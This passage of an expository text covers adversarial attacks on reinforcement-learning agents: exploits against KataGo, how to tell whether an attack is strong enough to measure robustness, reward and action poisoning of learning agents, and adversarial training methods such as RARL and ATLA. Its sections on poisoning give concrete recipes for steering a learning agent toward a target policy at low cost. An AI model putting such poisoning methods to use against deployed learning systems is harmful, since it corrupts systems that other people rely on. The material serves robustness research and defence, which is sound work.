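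The first attack took 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. It tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. Against KataGo without search, it won 99.9 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. Training this cyclic attacker took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo.

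Both attackers play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned the cyclic attack from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Such win rates give a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, which is the amount by which a best response's win rate exceeds the value of the game. If two players swap colours between games, the value is 50 per cent by symmetry. An attacker that wins 97 per cent of games would then show that the policy's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

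KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated nine times between training a new attacker and retraining the program against it. In the second, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the architecture. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

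| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | The same cyclic attacker | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, after further training | 4,096 | 65% |
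| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack does not use a ring, and it took 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training.

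All three defences and search made attacks harder, but Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every program. The vision transformer was vulnerable too, so KataGo's type of network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program mainly against copies of itself leaves blind spots that the copies don't exploit.

### How weak attacks overstate robustness

Three programs in the nine-round series looked robust because the attackers trained against them won few games, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that these three programs were no more robust than the last program in the series.

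A tester can detect some undertrained attackers by comparing them with other strategies the attacker could have used, such as random noise or ordinary play. An optimal attack does at least as much harm as any of these. The sumo attackers that won 62 and 45 per cent fail this test, so the agents they attacked are less robust than those results suggest. SA-RL fails it in Pong, where a simple one-step attack did more harm, lowering the agent's score to −10 by making its preferred action less likely.

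Giving the attacker more freedom should also never reduce the harm. In Freeway, SHIFT-I lowered the undefended agent's average score to 6.2 when it could use its guided attack on a quarter of the steps, but only to 12.2 when it could use it on every step. The second attacker could have made the same attacks as the first, so its guidance must have steered it toward less harmful ones.

Training curves are less reliable. The new attacker against the nine-round program stopped improving at a win rate of 4 per cent when the program used 4,096 visits of search. The final attacker of the series won 42 per cent of games even when the program used sixteen times as much search, so a tester who relied on the first attacker's training curve might have wrongly concluded that the program was nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

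Restarting the search helps when it can get stuck on a weak attack. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of finding a strong attack, five runs all miss it 33 per cent of the time, and fourteen all miss it about 4 per cent of the time. Gleave and colleagues ran five for each agent and kept the best, as a real attacker would. Averaging the runs would have made the agents look more robust. The tester should then measure the best attack again in new episodes, since luck probably inflated its score in the first trials.

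The runs should also start from different attacker policies. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the cyclic attacker that had not yet learned to use rings.

An attack based on an inaccurate Q-function can miss a weakness no matter how many times the tester restarts it, because every run uses the same wrong estimates. The tester can check the Q-function by forcing each action in a sample of states, letting the agent continue, and comparing the actual returns with the Q-values. Even accurate Q-values only predict returns without later attacks, so the tester should also train an attacker on the returns of whole episodes.

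A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness if it was designed for another policy. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although human players have since beaten both with the same strategy. Similarly, the 0 wins in 50 games against KataGo in May 2023 came from an old attacker playing a new policy. The usual 95 per cent interval for that result allows a true win rate of up to 7 per cent for the old attacker. It does not limit the win rate of a retrained attacker, which later won 47 per cent of games.

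The attacker should train against the finished system, including any filter, detector or search that will run with the policy. The tester can first try the attack method on a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as the lava grid of McMahan and colleagues, where value iteration gives the true worst case. This will expose errors in the code and in the attacker's objective, but it won't reveal whether the attack method fails on larger problems.

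For those, the tester can at least report how much effort went into the attack. Tseng and colleagues compare the attacker's training compute with the agent's. Their new attacker against the nine-round program won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5 per cent of the program's compute, so a test that stopped at 1 per cent could have missed this attack.

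## Attacks on an agent that is still learning

Some agents keep learning after release. For example, a recommender system that treats clicks as rewards uses them to update its policy, so false clicks can change its behaviour. Researchers call this kind of interference poisoning.

Learning also complicates the attacker's problem, because the same false reward can have different effects at different times. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds the agent's Q-table to the attacker's state, which becomes (s, a, s′, r, Q). The attacker again faces an MDP with fixed rules, but it has infinitely many states because Q-values can be any real numbers. For other agents, the attacker's state would include visit counts or network weights.

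### The cheapest route to a target policy

A poisoning attacker usually wants the agent to adopt a particular target policy π†, and to change as little as possible in the process:

minimise the total cost of the alterations

subject to the agent adopting π†

The details depend on how the agent learns. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that receives a complete table of rewards and computes the best policy for it. The attacker replaces the true table R with R̂, chosen to solve

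min ‖R̂ − R‖₂ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

Here ‖R̂ − R‖₂ is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered rewards, and ρ̂(π) is the return of π under the altered rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the scale of a single reward. The margin ε prevents ties, which the agent could otherwise break against the attacker. The attacker needs to check only policies that differ from π† in one state.

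Attacking a learning agent through its rewards is a leader-follower problem. The attacker commits to a rule for altering the rewards, and the agent, unaware of the attacker, maximises the return it sees. The problem is usually not minimax, because the attacker's aim is not simply to minimise the agent's return.

Suppose there is one state with two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0, and the attacker wants the second action to look better by 0.1. The attacker must then change the difference between the rewards by 1.1. If x is the cut to the first reward and y the increase in the second, the attacker minimises x² + y² subject to x + y = 1.1, which gives x = y = 0.55.

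| Attack | Rewards the agent sees | Euclidean distance | Cost per step once the agent has switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change both | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Lower only the first | −0.1 and 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Raise only the second | 1 and 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An attacker who edits a stored table of rewards once should change the rewards for both the action it wants the agent to avoid and the action it wants the agent to take. If the attacker instead falsifies rewards while the agent learns, and wants to keep the total change small, it should lower only the reward for the unwanted action, because it then changes nothing when the agent takes the wanted one.

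That attacker's total change to the rewards depends on the agent's regret, which is how much less the agent earns over a run than the best policy would have. Each try of the first action adds 0.1 to the agent's regret under the false rewards. If its regret over 10,000 steps is at most 10, the agent tries that action at most 100 times, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most 110 in total. Changing both rewards would bring the total to 5,500.

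Good learning algorithms have sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If an attacker doesn't need to tamper when the agent takes the target actions, its total tampering therefore also grows sublinearly, so attacking a more efficient agent can require less tampering.

### Reward poisoning that adapts to the agent

In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ and tries to minimise the number of steps on which the agent's Q-table disagrees with the target. They prove that Q-learning's estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true Q-values, so an attacker with a small enough Δ must fail. They also give a larger threshold for Δ, above which an attack always succeeds.

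In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, attacks must fail if they can change each reward by less than 0.05, and can succeed if they can change it by more than 0.95. The second threshold is higher than necessary, since lowering one reward and raising the other by just over 0.5 each is enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between the best action and the rest, which raises the first threshold.

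In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker gives the same false reward every time the agent makes a given move. The attacker must wait for the agent to explore the states that matter, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's Q-table and uses it to lure the agent to those states.

An attacker that knows the learning rate can compute the reward that will give its preferred action the highest value after the next update. In the earlier Q-learning example, a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5 raised an entry from 4 to 7. The attacker must subtract slightly more than 4 from that reward to leave the entry below another action's value of 5.

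Zhang and colleagues proved that in grid worlds their adaptive attack needs only polynomially many steps, provided that Δ is large and the attacker cares about few states. They tested it on a chain of five states where the agent should move right to reach a goal, but the attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the left end. Under the adaptive attack with Δ = 1, the agent did not match the attacker's target for about 30 of 100,000 steps, compared with about 9,430 under a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2. This comparison uses different limits, but raising the limit helped non-adaptive attacks only slightly. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage.

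Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker by deep reinforcement learning. When training started from their hand-designed attack, the attacker needed 13 steps instead of 30. An attacker trained from scratch did not achieve all the target actions in any of four larger tests, probably because it explored too little.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that finding a near-optimal attack on a deep learning agent is almost impossible without knowledge of the environment or the algorithm. The paper therefore aims for efficient attacks instead. It assumes only that the agent learns well enough to find optimal or nearly optimal actions in many environments.

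### Tasks that resist reward poisoning

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attack with sublinear cost is possible in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features. The attacker looks for false reward parameters that give the target policy the largest possible margin ε*, while leaving the rewards for target actions unchanged and keeping the parameters within a fixed size. If ε* is positive, an attack with sublinear cost works against any agent with sublinear regret. Otherwise, no such attack exists.

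For example, suppose a robot can travel indoors, outdoors, or half of each, and models reward as a linear function of the fraction of the route that is outdoors. The mixed route's estimated reward is always the average of the other two, so no false rewards can make it look strictly better than both. An attacker that wants the robot to take the mixed route has ε* = 0, so the attack fails.

This protection depends partly on the agent. A robot that kept a separate estimate for each route would come to rate the mixed route best if the attacker lowered the rewards for the other two. Under the theorem, a task is robust if at least one standard algorithm resists the attack, and the proof uses an algorithm that exploits the linear structure.

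Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also learned linear approximations of deep reinforcement learning environments and applied the test to them. The test correctly predicted which approximations were easy to poison, but the researchers warn that its predictions may not hold for the original environments.

### Action poisoning

An action poisoner replaces the agent's action, and the agent attributes the result to the action it chose. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) begins with an obvious attack that works badly. Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the attacker wants the agent to choose the second. If the attacker swaps the first two, the agent learns to choose the second. But the environment then executes the first, so the agent still receives a reward of 1, and the attacker has to intervene at almost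 every step.

Their better attack leaves the target action alone and replaces every other action with the worst one. The agent then sees payoffs of 0, 0.5 and 0. In tasks with several steps, the worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The expected number of interventions is at most

regret / Δ_min

where Δ_min is the smallest gap in any state between the target action and the worst one. With a regret of 10 and a gap of 0.5, the attacker intervenes at most 20 times on average.

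The attack requires the target action to be better than the worst action in every state. It fails in the two-action example because the target action gives a reward of 0 and the attacker has no worse action to substitute. A reward poisoner can still succeed there if it is allowed to report negative rewards.

Liu and Lai also designed a version of the attack for an attacker that doesn't know the environment and must estimate the worst action from what it observes. The number of actions it changes still grows sublinearly, and only logarithmically against UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that explores efficiently.

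### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, the attacker has to make the target policy their only equilibrium and rule out approximate equilibria far from the target, since the agents might settle on one of those. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) proves that changing only actions can fail even if the attacker knows the whole environment. Changing only rewards can also fail if the false rewards must stay in the normal range of 0 to 1. Both results apply to attackers whose rule depends only on the current situation.

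A two-step task with one agent, a robot, shows the difficulty. The robot first turns left or right and receives a reward of 0.2 either way. It then lands in a rich area, where the reward is 1, or a poor one, where the reward is 0.1. Turning right leads to the rich area 90 per cent of the time, and turning left only 10 per cent of the time. The attacker wants the robot to turn left.

| Attack when the robot turns right | Apparent return from left | Apparent return from right |
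|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| Report a reward of 0 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Replace the turn with left | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do both | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The attacker could also lower the rewards in the rich area, but the robot would keep landing there 10 per cent of the time, so the total amount of tampering would grow linearly.

The mixed attack in the last row also works with several agents. Whenever an agent departs from its target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. With m agents, each with regret at most R, the expected cost is at most 2mR/R_min, where R_min is the smallest reward any agent receives for following the target policy and must be positive.

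Liu and Lai also give conditions under which one channel is enough. For action poisoning, every state must have a joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. A two-agent zero-sum game can never meet this condition, because whatever hurts one agent helps the other.

An attacker with its own reward function may not know which policy to aim for. In that case, it first controls all the actions while it learns a good target policy. If this phase takes K^(2/3) of K episodes (10,000 of a million, for example), then the attack cost and the attacker's own lost reward both grow in proportion to K^(2/3) against V-learning, an algorithm for learning in Markov games.

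### Steering an optimistic learner without falsifying anything

An opponent can also shape what an agent learns through its ordinary moves. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study this in a bandit problem, which has one state and actions with unknown rewards. Their agent uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. In round t, it chooses the action with the highest value of

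average reward so far + c√(ln t / N)

where N is how often it has tried the action and c sets how much it explores. The second term is an optimistic bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Each cell below gives the agent's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays X | Attacker plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays action 1 | 1, 0 | 0.45, 1 |
| Agent plays action 2 | 0, 0 | 0.55, 0 |

The attacker plays X until the agent has received about 1,000 rewards of 1 for action 1, and then switches to Y. Action 2 now gives a higher reward, but the agent keeps choosing action 1 for about 3,500 more rounds.

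Despite the paper's title, the agent's optimism eventually led it to switch from action 1 to action 2. By the formula, with the paper's c = 0.2, action 1 had an average of about 0.57 and a bonus of 0.01 at the switch, while action 2 had an average of 0 from a single early trial and a bonus of 0.58. The agent had stayed with action 1 for so long because it averaged over its whole history.

The evidence that this deception benefits the attacker is weak. Over 200,000 rounds, the deceptive attacker earned 150,188, compared with 95,009 for one that committed to its Stackelberg strategy from the start. That strategy plays X with probability 1/11, which makes the agent indifferent between its actions. Under the theory's assumption that the agent then chooses action 1, the attacker would earn 181,818, but the UCB agent chose action 1 only about half the time. If the attacker played X a fifth of the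 time, the agent would earn 0.56 from action 1 and only 0.44 from action 2, and the attacker would earn about 160,000 without deception.

Kocabay and colleagues prove that deception beats the Stackelberg value when the gains while the agent is trapped exceed the losses from luring it in. In this run, the gains were about 320 and the losses about 910. Deception also lost heavily on average in their randomly generated games. A simple detector that reset the agent's estimates after a drop in reward shortened the trap to three rounds.

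### What each attacker must know

| Attack | About the environment | About the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least-change poisoning of a reward table | Everything | That it maximises return under the table it receives |
| Adaptive reward poisoning of Q-learning | Everything | The algorithm and the current Q-table |
| Reward poisoning in a linear MDP | Everything, for the proven attack | That its regret is sublinear |
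| Action poisoning | Nothing in advance | That its regret is sublinear |
| Mixed attack on several agents | Nothing in advance, if given a target policy | That their regret is sublinear |
| Steering a UCB agent | Both players' payoffs | Its counts, averages and approximate exploration setting |

The attackers that know nothing in advance still have to see every state, action and reward. Keeping the learning algorithm secret gives little protection, because several of these attacks require only that the algorithm learn efficiently.

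### Optimising against every plausible true reward

An agent that suspects poisoning can work backwards from the rewards it sees. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the attacker made the smallest change that achieved its margin ε. Only some true reward tables R would have led such an attacker to produce the observed table R̂, and the agent prepares for the worst of them:

max_π min_R ρ(π) subject to R̂ being the least-change attack on R

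where ρ(π) is the scaled return under R. This is a zero-sum problem in which the unknown true rewards play the part of the attacker.

In the one-state example, the agent sees 0.45 and 0.55. If it knows that ε is 0.1, the true rewards must be 0.45 + z and 0.55 − z for some z ≥ 0. An agent that plays the first action with probability p then earns

0.55 − 0.1p + z(2p − 1)

If p is below 1/2, a large z makes the agent's expected reward as low as the attacker likes. If p is at least 1/2, the worst case is z = 0, and the best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees 0.5. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so the agent earns 0.5, whereas an undefended agent would earn 0.

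In general, the defence policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, so the agent can compute a lower bound on its true return without knowing the true rewards. McMahan and colleagues write that this defence cannot be computed efficiently, but Banihashem and colleagues reduce the computation to a linear program for finite MDPs with known transition probabilities.

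The defence roughly halves the loss caused by the attack when actions have little effect on which states come next, as in the example. When actions have a large effect, the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the attacker's target policy under some true rewards.

The guarantee also depends on the attacker making the smallest possible change. If the attacker reported rewards of 2 and 2.1 in place of 1 and 0, the agent would compute a guarantee of 2.05 but earn 0.5. Random noise added after the attack also interferes with the defence, which identifies tampering by looking for actions that fall short of the target by exactly the margin.

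An agent that doesn't know the margin has to assume an upper limit on it. If the limit is too low, the agent concludes that the rewards are genuine and adopts the target policy. With no limit, it distrusts even rewards that nobody has tampered with. If two actions had true rewards of 0 and 1, it would choose each half the time and earn 0.5 on average, when it could have earned 1.

An attacker that knows the largest margin the agent allows for can use a larger one. If that limit is 0.2, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 defeats the defence and increases the size of the change from 0.78 to 1.06. Banihashem and colleagues leave open the game in which the attacker chooses its margin and the agent chooses its limit, each anticipating the other.

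## Training a policy against a learned attacker

A tester holds the policy fixed and looks for the strongest attack on it. A designer who wants a better policy has to search over policies as well, and each change to the policy may change which attack is strongest. Against an attacker that minimises the agent's return, the problem is to find the policy that attains

max_π min_μ J(π,μ)

Some small problems have exact solutions. For larger ones, designers usually train two neural networks against each other, one for the agent and one for the attacker.

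### When the best defence is easy to compute

McMahan and colleagues showed that an attacker can find its best attack on any of the four channels in polynomial time. Finding the agent's best defense can be much harder if the attacker can falsify observations.

If it can, computing even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, including when both sides are restricted to memoryless policies. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof works even when the attacker has no choices to make. Suppose a robot's camera cannot tell certain corridors apart, and the feasible set contains exactly one image for each corridor. The attacker is then equivalent to a bad sensor. A method that found good defences would therefore also find good policies for every partially observable MDP, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

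The problem becomes easy if the agent sees the full state and the attacker can change only states, actions and rewards. Suppose a robot can steer in five directions, numbered from left to right, and executing them gives returns of 2, 10, −50, 6 and 5. An attacker sees the robot's command and can shift it by one place. If the robot chooses direction 2, the attacker shifts it to 3 and the robot gets −50. Directions 3 and 4 are just as bad. Direction 1 secures 2 and direction 5 secures 5, so the robot should choose 5. With many steps, the same calculation gives

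V(s) = max_a min_{a† ∈ B(s,a)} [ R(s,a†) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a†) V(s′) ]

The defence is easy to compute because the attacker moves last, so the robot need not randomise and the designer only has to compare single actions. McMahan and colleagues show that when the attacker minimises the agent's return and rewards take finitely many values, the designer can compute an optimal memoryless defence in polynomial time, or learn one from polynomially many samples.

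They also claim a polynomial-time method for attackers with other goals, in episodes of fixed length. It works backwards from the last step, choosing the agent's best action at each one. This ignores the value of a threat. Suppose an attacker can divert a robot into either of two corridors. In the first, the robot can continue, which gives each side a reward of 1, or stop, which gives each 0. In the second, the robot gets 10 and the attacker 0.5. Under the backward method, the robot continues in the first corridor, so the attacker sends it there and the robot gets 1. If the robot instead commits to stopping in the first corridor, the attacker prefers the second, and the robot gets 10. The backward method therefore finds a policy that the agent never wants to depart from, but it can miss the best policy to commit to. This problem does not arise when the attacker's goal is to minimise the agent's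 return, because a threat by the agent to lower its own return would not deter that attacker.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Robots with continuous states and actions are too complex for these exact methods. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method for such robots, known as RARL. It was designed less to handle malicious attackers than to handle differences between a simulator and the real world. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect on a walking robot resembles an extra force on its feet. RARL therefore trains the robot against an attacker that pushes it.

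The idea comes from control engineering, where H-infinity control treats nature as an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance. Morimoto and Doya brought it into reinforcement learning in their 2005 paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning* with the actor-disturber-critic method. The actor chooses the control, the disturber chooses the disturbance, and the critic estimates the resulting value. Pinto and colleagues describe RARL as an extension of this method to deep neural networks.

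RARL is a zero-sum Markov game in which both players see the state and act simultaneously. The attacker has its own set of actions, whereas in action-robust training it chooses from the agent's. Pinto and colleagues compare sharing actions in this way to a student and an instructor fighting for control of a dual-control car. They prefer an attacker that targets the robot's weak points and can do things the robot cannot.

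Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the attacker's network fixed. Run the robot against it, and use the results to update the robot's network so that it earns more reward.
2. Hold the robot's network fixed. Run the two together again, and update the attacker's network so that the robot earns less.

Each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm will work. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO, which limits how far each update can change a policy. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The table lists the attacker's forces and the average return of the best policy from each method, tested without disturbances.

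| Simulated robot | Where the attacker pushes | Numbers it chooses per step | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Centre of the pole | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 6 | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 3 | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 2 | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 4 | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policies lost almost no performance in undisturbed conditions, and on two tasks they did better. RARL also had the higher average over all 50 runs on every task except the pendulum, where the methods tied. Its policies performed better under changes in the robots' mass and in friction, which was the original aim.

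Pinto and colleagues also froze the finished policies and trained new attackers against them, which is a much stronger test than random pushes. RARL's policies again did better, but the new attackers used the same kinds of force as the ones in training. The policies may still fail against other kinds of force, such as a pull on the torso when the training attackers only pushed the feet.

The attackers learned sensible strategies. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the attacker pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and might run off its track. Pushing the other way would have let the cart keep the pole upright by slowing down.

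The designer has to set a limit on these forces. If the limit is zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training, and if it is too high, the robot always fails and learns nothing. Pinto and colleagues present the force limit as a substitute for deciding what fraction of the worst environments to prepare for. A stronger attacker makes the robot prepare for rarer and worse conditions, but no formula converts a force limit into that fraction.

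### Why gradient training can miss the equilibrium

RARL repeats its two phases "until convergence", but there is no proof that they converge. A game in which each player chooses one number shows what can go wrong. The agent chooses x, the attacker chooses y, and the agent receives xy. The point x = y = 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own number.

Now suppose both players follow their gradients in steps of size h. The agent's return rises with x at rate y, and with y at rate x, so the updates are

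x ← x + hy

y ← y − hx

The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as they were at the start. A smaller h slows the spiral but never brings the players closer.

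If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to the agent's new x instead of its old one, the spiral becomes a loop. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with h = 0.1, their distance from the origin stays between about 0.976 and 1.026. Longer training phases don't make the players converge either. Suppose x and y must lie between −1 and 1, and each player trains until it has found its best response. Against y = 1 the agent moves to x = 1, the attacker answers with y = −1, the agent moves to x = −1, and the attacker returns to y = 1, which starts the cycle again.

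The same thing happens in rock, paper, scissors if each player learns to beat only the other's latest choice. A designer who watches the returns during such training sees the agent and the attacker take turns winning, and may stop it while the agent happens to be ahead.

Gradient training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) study the payoff x²y² − xy, which also has its equilibrium at x = y = 0. Both gradients vanish wherever xy = 0.5. At x = 1 and y = 0.5, for example, the agent receives −0.25, the lowest payoff it could get against that attacker. Moving x to either 0 or 2 would raise the payoff to 0.

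Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that players who start with xy above 0.5 end up stuck on this curve, if their steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. Their proof also shows that players' distance from the equilibrium never changes under this motion, so those who start within a distance of 1 circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it, although the paper says that other starting points may lead there. Players can't escape such traps by scaling their steps by the exact curvature of the payoff, because xy then stays constant.

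### Sampling policies with noise

One response, from Kamalaruban and colleagues, is to look for a mixed strategy instead of a single pair of networks. A mixed strategy here is a probability distribution over each player's possible network weights. Storing this distribution exactly is impossible, so they sample from it with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient but adds random noise to every step so that the weights keep moving among good values.

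In the x²y² − xy game, the noise knocks the players off the curve where they would otherwise be stuck. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the product xy then falls on average toward its equilibrium value of 0. The drop over two steps is small, about 0.01 with a step size of 0.1 and both players starting at the same value. They don't prove that the players reach the equilibrium.

They then trained eight simulated robots against an attacker that blended its action, with a weight of 0.1, into the robot's. Across a range of masses and friction levels, the sampling method generally outperformed two methods that did not use sampling. It also succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where the action-robust training of Tessler and colleagues had failed.

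The mixed strategy itself may not have produced these gains. The method outputs a single averaged network for each player, so the deployed robot doesn't draw its policy from a distribution. Kamalaruban and colleagues also trained policies with their noisy updates but no attacker, and these were about as robust as, or more robust than, policies trained against an attacker with ordinary gradient updates. Better exploration may therefore explain much of the improvement. Tuning also favoured their method, since they kept the best of 24 noise settings for it and the best of 6 for each of the others. They claim only that sampling makes training more stable, and take no position on whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal.

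### Populations of attackers

Training against several attackers is another way to keep the agent from adapting only to the latest one. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that new attackers could easily exploit agents trained against a single attacker. They instead initialized several attackers with different random weights and drew one for each training episode. The agent could no longer do well by preparing for only one attacker, and its policy became more robust.

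The double oracle method chooses the population more systematically, by solving a series of small games. In rock, paper, scissors, if both players start with only rock, the best reply is paper, so each adds paper to its list of moves. In the game restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both to play paper. The best reply to that is scissors, so each adds scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply beats this mixture, so the method stops. An agent that discarded its old strategies would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

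For robots, each strategy on the list is a trained network, and finding a best reply requires a full run of reinforcement learning. The designer plays every agent against every attacker to fill in the payoff table, then solves it as a matrix game. In a finite game, the procedure always reaches an equilibrium if every best reply is exact. Neural networks provide only approximate replies, so the method can stop too early if training produces a weak attacker.

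*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to attacks that are linked over time. Many earlier methods let the attacker choose each disturbance independently of the one before, so it could reverse direction at every step, unlike a real gust of wind. Liang and colleagues limit how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next. The attacker's options then depend on its last disturbance, which the agent may not be able to see, so the game is partially observable. In their tests on simulated robots, policies from an approximate equilibrium resisted both linked and unlinked attacks better than policies from earlier methods did.

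### Alternating training on observations

RARL's alternating scheme also works for an attacker that falsifies observations, but training the agent becomes harder because it never sees the true state. With the attacker fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP and may need memory, whereas in RARL it faces an ordinary MDP.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, illustrate this with a robot on a small grid with traps. Without attacks, the robot's exact optimal policy reaches the target. An attacker that can shift the observed position by one square can make the robot hit a trap repeatedly. The example contains no neural network, so the weakness lies in the policy itself. A policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the damage from this attacker, but it is only a best response to one known attacker,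 and a new attacker might exploit it.

Zhang and colleagues' training method, ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training their SA-RL attacker, much as RARL does with its two players. The agent's network can be an LSTM, which carries information forward from one step to the next. The agent must learn from the false observations throughout training. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the true states to estimate values during training, the results got worse.

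They trained 21 agents for each setting, attacked all of them in six ways and reported results for the agent with the median robustness. In the table, the first figure is the average return without an attack and the second is the return under the strongest attack they found. SA-PPO adds their SA-MDP paper's penalty on sensitive policies.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
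|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

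Memory helps on every robot, but only when combined with adversarial training. An agent with memory and ordinary training earned −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under the strongest attack. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes, while the learned attacker exposes weaknesses in the strategy. The penalty helps most on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers. A strong penalty can reduce return even without attacks, and at its highest setting it lowered an SA-PPO Hopper agent's return to 1,436.

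### How much robustness costs

On three of the four robots, the most robust policy earns less than the ordinary one when nobody attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a fraction p of HalfCheetah's episodes are under the strongest attack. The average returns are then

7,117 − 7,777p for the ordinary policy

6,157 − 1,351p for the robust policy

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.15, so the robust policy is better if more than about 15 per cent of episodes are under attack. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 23 per cent for Walker2d and 7 per cent for Ant. On Hopper, the robust policy has the higher return both with and without an attack.

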